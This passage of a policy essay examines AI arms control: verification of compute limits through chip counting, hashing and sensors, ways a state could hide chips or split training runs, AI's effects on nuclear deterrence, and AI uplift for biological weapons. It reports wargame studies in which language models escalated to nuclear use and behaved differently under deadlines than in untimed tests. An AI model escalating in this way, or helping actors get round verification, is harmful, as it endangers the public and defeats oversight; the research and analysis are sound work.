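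Stuxnet is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project. This computer worm, reportedly built by American and Israeli agencies, got into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Iranian engineers seem not to have known for some time that they were under attack. Even so, Abecassis notes that the worm probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Estimates of the delay it caused range from almost nothing to about two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing during the attack and that discovering the worm may have made Iran more careful. By 2013 Iran had installed some 19,000 centrifuges. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, it removed about two-thirds of them and let inspectors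 monitor the rest. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed its limits.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists. The United States then dropped its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain, and struck two other sites. An early American intelligence report estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors lost track of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Before the attack, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a bomb. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which made it harder to know whether that was still true.

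The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, only eight months after the first strikes, so they evidently did not think those strikes had solved the problem. It is too early to say how much time the second campaign gained, or whether it made Iran's leaders more determined to have a bomb or less able to pursue one. In March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Hendrycks and Khoja are clearly right that data centres are easy to hit, but Iran hit these in retaliation, and in third countries.

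A delay of a year or two might matter more in AI than it did in Iran, because the leaders in the AI race are months apart. But these attackers were far stronger than their targets, and they still had to choose between attacking again, negotiating and accepting the risk.

### Targets that can hit back

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons at the time of these attacks. Governments have been much more cautious with countries that might retaliate on a larger scale. In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about acting together. The Soviet Union was not interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. By 1969 China had a small number of nuclear weapons. During fighting on the Sino-Soviet border that year, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear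 facilities. Washington was opposed, and the Soviet Union did not attack them.

Under MAIM, nuclear powers would threaten each other in a way they have so far avoided. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Pakistan let it be known that it would retaliate against Indian nuclear sites. But in December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they still exchange lists of them every January. Mazarr proposes giving data centres the same protection.

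## Could limits on AI be verified?

Governments would have less reason to threaten each other's data centres if each could check what the other was building there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well nuclear inspectors have done a similar job. The strongest systems, such as IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol and the on-site checks of New START, have had no known major failure. But few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under them, so the sample is small. Earlier, weaker systems repeatedly missed secret sites, as in Iraq.

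The strong verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities. Washington and Moscow let inspectors see medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore advises governments to set up an inspection system for AI early, even one with gaps, and to give it legal powers that can expand quickly when politics allow. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less, but engineers would first have to find affordable ways to check a chip without seeing its owner's data.

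### Why inspectors would count chips

Nearly all proposals would have inspectors monitor AI training chips and the data centres that house them, instead of software. Anyone can copy software in minutes and hide it on a disk, and an inspector who reads it learns its owner's most valuable secrets. Chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive, hard to make and easy to count. Developers of leading models need thousands of them, which together use a lot of electricity and give off considerable heat.

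Advanced AI chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, that only three firms make the fast memory they need, and that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could register each new chip before it reached a customer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

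### What a treaty might say

One of the most detailed draft treaties is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It measures a training run by the number of operations (additions or multiplications) it takes. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban new training runs that large. People could keep using existing models.

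Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would run an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also restrict research that makes AI generally more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is willing to sign the treaty yet and suggest starting with confidence-building measures.

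Other drafts are much looser. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a hard limit on the size of a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. These limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model.

### How an inspection would work

Governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that none left the building. The operator would declare each large training run before starting it and keep a tamper-evident log. At regular intervals, a computer would turn the data in the chips' memory into a short string of digits called a hash, which the operator would give to the inspectors. Any later change to the data would produce a different hash, so the operator could not alter the record of the run without creating a mismatch. Inspectors would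 pick a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them in a small data centre that both sides trusted, and if the results matched, the operator had probably told the truth.

The inspectors would also have to check that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were available, much as the IAEA balances a plant's stock of uranium:

unexplained chip-days = (chips × days) − chip-days that inspectors have verified

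Suppose a data centre has 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100. Over 100 days it has three million chip-days. If inspectors verify 95% of them, the remaining 150,000 chip-days would be enough for a secret training run of about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit in the MIRI draft. To rule out a violation at this one site, inspectors would have to account for about 99% of the chip-days.

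In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose using several largely independent methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They list six: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table also includes methods from other proposals.

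| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Usable now, but needs many inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of secret work | Usable now; effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and recruitment | Already in use, but hard to share as proof |
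| Security features in chips | Exactly what a chip has run | Some exist; a government could probably defeat them |
| Taps on network cables | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | Pilots |
| Power and current sensors | Whether the chips are as busy as declared | Early experiments |
| Limits on data leaving a group of chips | That the group is not helping to train a model elsewhere | Needs only small changes to existing equipment |
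| Proof that a model no longer exists | That no copy survives | Unsolved |

The methods of verifying limits on AI that work now mostly depend on people. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that most technical methods needed years of research, although inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. One promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and records the chip's activity, might take less than two years to design and test.

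By summer 2026, some of this work had reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's trial of network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has set up racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, publishing its results even when a method fails. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200 to test whether the electric current feeding a chip can reveal what the chip is doing.

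All this is still far from a system that could withstand a hostile government with tens of thousands of chips. The most demanding kind of audit would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researchers who defined this standard say it is not yet feasible. If the technology falls short, inspectors can switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This crude method works, but it would also stop all the harmless work the chips were doing.

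### How many chips a violation takes

The number of chips that a training run needs depends on its size, the speed of the chips and the time available:

chips = operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips if it lasts 100 days and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could get the same result two years later with a ninth as many chips, about 3,200.

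Nuclear weapons have changed far less in this respect. Even critics who say a bomb needs much less plutonium than the 6 kg used at Nagasaki put the figure at one to three kilograms, which is at most a sixfold reduction in 80 years. At a threefold reduction a year, AI developers would achieve the same reduction in under 20 months.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, which fits the best-known historical estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 6.3. More recent estimates tend to be higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for individual models that matched an older model's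 ability with less compute. The median gain was about tenfold a year, but the cases ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60.

The table shows how these rates would affect the run of 10²⁶ operations. Satellites can reliably find data centres with roughly 10,000 chips or more, and the MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored.

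| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 8,900 | 22 months | 12.8 years |
| 3 times | 3,200 | 12 months | 6.8 years |
| 10 times | 290 | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 8 | 3 months | 1.8 years |

Progress under a treaty might be slower than any of these estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations whose benefits grow with the amount of compute a developer uses. If so, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow improvement in methods.

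On the other hand, the pace has recently picked up at OpenAI, which published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't mean that methods are improving seven times faster, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. This is plausible, and a few months of data from one company can't rule it out. Still, a negotiator in late 2026 would be unwise to plan on less than threefold.

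Compute limits would therefore have to be lowered often, and each reduction would bring more and smaller sites under inspection. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies base limits partly on loss, a measure of a model's prediction error that tracks its ability more directly than compute does. Each company would agree not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but pointed out that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.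 A limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

A treaty could also slow the erosion by restricting research, as the MIRI draft does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that such a ban is easier to check while few people can advance the field and they need a lot of compute to test their ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of these people, few enough for inspectors to interview. But interviews would reveal little once AI systems did most of the research.

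### Finding the chips nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' task into tracking new chips, watching the chips at known sites, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but it has linked only 15% of the total to specific data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further investigation. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would be enough for about 35 simultaneous training runs like the one in the example.

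A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers are conspicuous on such a small building. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. These figures come from a single small study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying hard to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out 100,000.

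A developer could also split the 10²⁶ run across six sites with 5,000 chips each, each too small for that program to spot. Training across several sites is slower because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but AI companies keep publishing better ways to do it. At declared sites, inspectors could restrict connections so that chips can send out text but not the much larger volume of data that joint training requires. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic between undeclared sites, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

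### Copies, and limits on use

All of these methods aim to catch a violation before or during training, and it is much harder to do anything about one afterwards. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Its weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and training leaves copies on many chips. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copies remained. When South Africa gave up its bombs, the IAEA could compare the remaining uranium with the country's production records. Inspectors could not do the same for a model, because copying it uses up no material they could account for.

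A developer might also get around a training limit by distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 model, to make several much smaller models better at reasoning. The MIRI draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, but distillation on that scale probably takes less than a tenth of that. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, so it matters less if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model.

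If someone has already trained a dangerous model, a treaty must control use as well as training. At every site that could run the model, even small ones, inspectors would need to know either that the chips run only approved models or that nobody is using them for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to avoid this problem by stopping development early. That looked easier in 2025 than it does now, because AI does a growing share of AI research, and a model that is good enough at research can find better methods without a new large training run.

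### When inspection looks like espionage

Vaynman and another political scientist, Andrew Coe, identified a more basic problem than these technical difficulties in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the monitoring that a deal requires. A state has to see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is keeping its promises, but the same information would help it win a war. Sometimes one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, and then they can't agree even if both want to.

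After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein refused to cooperate fully with UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. His refusal looked like proof that he was hiding weapons, but he also had good reason to fear what the inspectors would learn. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. The United States and Britain had bombed some of those services' buildings in December 1998.

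The same danger led Vaynman and Volpe to put AI in their "dead zone" for arms control. One data centre may serve chatbot customers, train a new model and analyse intelligence for the armed forces. An inspector checking its records could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. As a test case, Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A joint office would receive narrow reports from data centres, compare them with the lists of chips, and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The treaty would ban only undeclared runs, so each country would get warning of the other's large runs without having to stop its own training.

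Suppose China fears that the reports reveal too much and decides to send less data. American analysts are now less sure that China is complying. They buy better AI software to get more out of the remaining data, but the software can also work out the timing of a Chinese laboratory's experiments or how often its chips fail, so China cuts the data again. Meanwhile, opponents of the treaty in Washington point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in 1963 over whether three inspections a year were enough.

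Daley wants inspection systems that report only whether a rule has been kept, and that let the inspected country check exactly what they collected. Daley also wants experts trusted by both countries to agree beforehand on which ways of cheating to test, so that critics can't keep inventing new ones. Scientists worked together like this on detecting nuclear tests for two decades before the test-ban treaty of 1996. Daley thinks there isn't that much time to do the same for AI, and expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

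Daley gives no way to tell how strong the cycle would be, and the covers on New START warheads show that good design can weaken it. Hashes and repeated samples could do the same for AI, but nobody has shown that they work against a determined state. Chinese and Western researchers are at least discussing the question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity.

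### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect any project above a certain size. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the following month that he would favour such an agency. It could use most of the IAEA's methods, including accounting, site visits and cameras. But it would have no equivalent of the IAEA's dust samples, because an illegal training run leaves no such trace in the building.

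An agency could also give countries a reason to join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and its chemical counterpart, the OPCW, help members with peaceful uses of the technology, and suggests that an AI body could similarly share safe applications. Countries without leading AI companies might well accept inspection in return for reliable access to chips.

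The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. If the agency's board finds a violation, it can report it to the Security Council, where the same five have a veto. An AI agency on this model would inspect nearly every country except the United States and China, the two that most need inspecting. The missile treaties are a better precedent for them, because each rival sent its own inspectors to the other. The MIRI draft allows for this by supporting independent checks by both countries.

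The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, rejects the whole approach, arguing that treaties that count and cap weapons don't suit a general-purpose technology, because countries compete in AI through their whole industrial base, including chips, talent and energy. This is a good objection to a treaty that tries to freeze the balance of AI power, but a weaker one to a rule about a few enormous training runs, which inspectors could check without measuring anyone's industrial strength. A small agency that registered chips, trained inspectors and tested equipment would be worth having even before the major powers agreed on any limit because, as Baker notes, strong inspection systems have grown out of weak ones.

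### How much cheating would matter

New START could work despite some cheating, because a few extra warheads would not have let either side escape retaliation. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a single successful secret project would be enough to make a treaty fail. The 29,000 chips in the example are 0.14% of the world's 20.2 million, so inspectors could account for 99.8% of all chips and still miss them. If progress cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, after two years the same run would need only 0.016% of today's stock.

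A real project would be somewhat easier to find than this suggests. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, and these often take more compute than the run itself. Developers also need skilled staff, any of whom might reveal the project.

Inspectors also have to find the project in time. If they have a 1% chance of discovering it on any given day, they have a 63% chance of finding it over a 100-day run. If other governments need the last 30 days to respond, inspectors have to find it within the first 70 days, and their chance falls to about 50%. That would deter a government that stood to gain no more from success than it would lose from exposure. A government that thought it would gain 50 times what it could lose would cheat unless the chance of timely discovery was above 98%, which would require a daily chance of more than 5%.

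Cheating matters less under a treaty that only requires countries to declare their training runs, because other countries keep developing AI. A secret project would have to overtake rivals' declared projects, which may be much larger. But Daley doubts that the leading country would agree even to declare its runs if a small lead were decisive, since warning its rivals would reduce its advantage.

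## Does AI weaken nuclear deterrence and the existing bans?

Nuclear deterrence and the weapons treaties still restrain states today, and AI could weaken both before governments agree on any limits for AI itself.

### The case for a disarming strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to carry out a disarming first strike. AI-assisted research could help it find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale adds that more precise missiles could destroy these targets with fewer deaths, making an attack easier for a leader to approve. Better missile defences would let the attacker tolerate missing a few targets.

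RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear deterrence in 2017 and concluded that even modestly better data on the location of enemy missiles could badly undermine a state's sense of security, as Government Executive (2018) reported.

The invented force of 1,000 warheads needs 200 to reach their targets. In the original calculation, 90% of the warheads at sea survived a surprise attack and 294 reached their targets. Suppose AI helps the enemy track submarines, so that only 30% of the warheads at sea survive.

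| Where | Before the attack | Survival rate | Survivors | Arrive (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At sea | 400 | 30% | 120 | 84 |
| On land | 600 | 10% | 60 | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 18% | 180 | 126 |

The state now falls 74 warheads short. To make up the difference, it would need about 350 more at sea, nearly double what it has there, or more than 1,000 more on land. Launching the land-based missiles on warning is the cheapest remedy and the most dangerous.

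But 126 large warheads could still kill tens of millions of people. The enemy in this example has pushed the state below its own planning standard, yet it could not attack safely.

Strategists disagree about how much such a change would matter. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described the dispute on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Most academics think that destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal is of almost no use, because the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so the ability to limit the damage is useful. A government that takes the second view has more reason to use AI to hunt for missiles, and its rivals have more reason to fear it.

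### What the attacker has to get right

Navies search for submarines mainly by sound because seawater blocks radar. This is getting harder as submarines become quieter and the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But a country would still have to put an enormous number of sensors in the water, some near the enemy's coast, where the enemy's navy could sabotage them. The enemy could also create false signals by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

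The attacker has to find every submarine at about the same time. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even with a 99% chance for each, at least one submarine would survive about one time in ten. In the example above, a single surviving submarine with 40 warheads could deliver 28 of them.

Mobile missiles look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks, and the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI is already good at sorting through such data. But the countermeasures are simple. A country can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, or drive the real ones faster and more often, none of which requires AI as good as its rival's.

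Missile defence has similar problems. A decoy usually costs less than an interceptor, and a country can disguise its missile tests so that an enemy's AI learns the wrong lessons from them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into the country. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would avoid missile defences.

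Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the hardest danger to judge. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and AI would not help a warhead reach them, but it might find a flaw in the software that carries orders. The attacker could not test its method on the real network without risking discovery, which might start a war. Even cutting off a government may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if its leaders are dead.

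Fearon argues more generally that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Air traffic software improves through use, but a first strike happens once, against an enemy trying to deceive the attacker. A general can also choose where to send launchers by flipping a coin, and no amount of intelligence can predict the result. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that could supply false signals faster than the enemy could check them.

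### Speed, and small arsenals

These arguments are strong if countries have time to respond, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that they might not. The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, before the Soviet navy adapted, although it never came close to finding them all. Faster AI progress could give one country a larger advantage of this kind. The threatened country would see sensors placed across an ocean, but it might not notice a better program for analysing existing data, so it might not know that it needed to adapt.

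Winter-Levy cites one expert who expects missile submarines to remain secure for 20 years or more. That forecast seems too confident, given how soon AI may take over AI research. Still, even a brilliantly designed sensor would have to be manufactured and installed on ships, and crews would have to be trained to use it. No president could be sure that the sensor worked until the attack was under way.

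The reassurance also applies less to countries with small arsenals. Russia and the United States have several kinds of nuclear forces, with hundreds of warheads in each. Britain relies entirely on submarines and may have only one at sea, so a rival would have much less to find and destroy. North Korea's arsenal is small too, and South Korea already plans to attack it with conventional missiles in a war. The Modern War Institute asks what would happen if South Korea acquired much better AI for tracking those weapons. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

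Large powers will probably keep the ability to retaliate, but they may do dangerous things to protect it. They could build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or move trucks carrying nuclear missiles faster. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, emphasises that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to disarm it could start a war, even if the rival had no means of winning one.

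### Minutes to decide

AI can also raise the danger of nuclear war without controlling any weapon. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a human acting on a bad warning may do as much harm as a faulty machine.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that AI would help "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Faster analysis is useful if it gives a president more time to think. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so processing radar data five minutes faster could leave that much longer to check the warning. In a crisis, though, each side may use the time saved to act sooner, and expect the other to do the same.

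The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest how AI might help and how it might fail. A good program could have checked the supposed attack against data from other satellites and radars within seconds. But there have been no real nuclear missile attacks to train it on, so engineers have to use simulations and exercises, like the one that caused the 1979 alarm. A program could learn Petrov's rule that a real first strike would involve more than a few missiles, but an enemy who knew about the rule could exploit it.

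Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A president would have more time and more advisers, but would face far greater pressure. Kimball also fears that software will draw up the list of options. The leader may then never hear about an option that the software left out.

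Conventional weapons can create the same confusion if AI picks their targets. A country's nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, radars and communications, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. In May 2025 India struck an air base near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Neither side used nuclear weapons, but a targeting program that ranks sites by military value might not account for the reasons a commander should leave such a place alone.

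### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one and told only the affected player that this was an accident.

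At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. One model chose it once, and accidents turned two lesser nuclear attacks into it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other reduced its violence only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this aggression. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

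The scoring probably explains some of the violence. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and the models had access to the running balance. An all-out attack could win the game outright if the other side did not launch one in the same turn. The game therefore left out much of the retaliation that real deterrence depends on. The percentages are also rough because they come from only 21 games.

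In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler design on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios in which eight models, including GPT-5.2, advised a real country by choosing from a fixed list of actions. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

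The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about escalation, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. This difference might reflect bias or what the models had learned about each country's actual policy. When advising China, for example, they sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

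The two experiments seem to show very different rates of nuclear use, but part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in a game. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in nearly half the games. With a 9% chance, they would be used in 95%. A model that seems cautious when it answers one question may therefore be much less safe over a long crisis.

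When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different.

Neither experiment shows how officials would use such advice, or how a system an army had built for the purpose would behave. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their models could not ask for more information or propose a conditional deal. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models often chose it on arms control questions and suggested conditional deals. In an earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, which included national security experts, models could be more aggressive than the humans. All these models are now out of date.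 The results don't give the probability of a nuclear war, but they are a good reason to test any system repeatedly before an officer relies on it.

### Does AI make forbidden weapons easier to get?

Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups with biological or chemical weapons than about a disarming strike. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard such weapons used to be to make. Although it had a lot of money and several trained scientists, its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than it intended, and its attempts to spread anthrax apparently harmed nobody.

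The first tests found that AI offered such groups little help. In 2024 RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with language models and some with only the internet, and experts judged the plans about equally workable. Models then improved quickly. On a 2025 test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions that summer.

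Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

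This trial is the best evidence so far that a lack of hands-on skill still stops most beginners. But a trained biologist might gain more from AI than a beginner, and the models in the trial are more than a year old. The risk has probably risen since then, though nobody can say by how much.

In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that their software had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents. They didn't make any of them. Finding a poison was never the main obstacle to making chemical weapons, and anyone who tried to produce one of these molecules would still have to buy the ingredients and survive the process. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans new poisons too, but inspectors and customs officers look mainly for listed chemicals.

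Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) warn in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI could help states as well as groups develop more sophisticated weapons. AI could also make a secret programme smaller. Former employees did much to expose the huge Biopreparat programme. If AI and automated laboratories let a few dozen people do the same work, there would be fewer people who could defect and fewer buildings to notice.

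### How a treaty reaches a small group

The biological and chemical weapons conventions bind states, and they reach terrorists and other private citizens only because each member must forbid its people to do what the treaty bans. When Aum Shinrikyo made its nerve gas, Japan had signed the chemical convention but had not ratified it, and no Japanese law specifically banned making the gas. Parliament passed one within weeks of the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway.

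In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 extended this duty to countries outside the treaties. It requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups, and to control exports of related materials. A committee collects reports on these laws, but it has no inspectors, and poor countries may lack the police or laboratories to enforce them.

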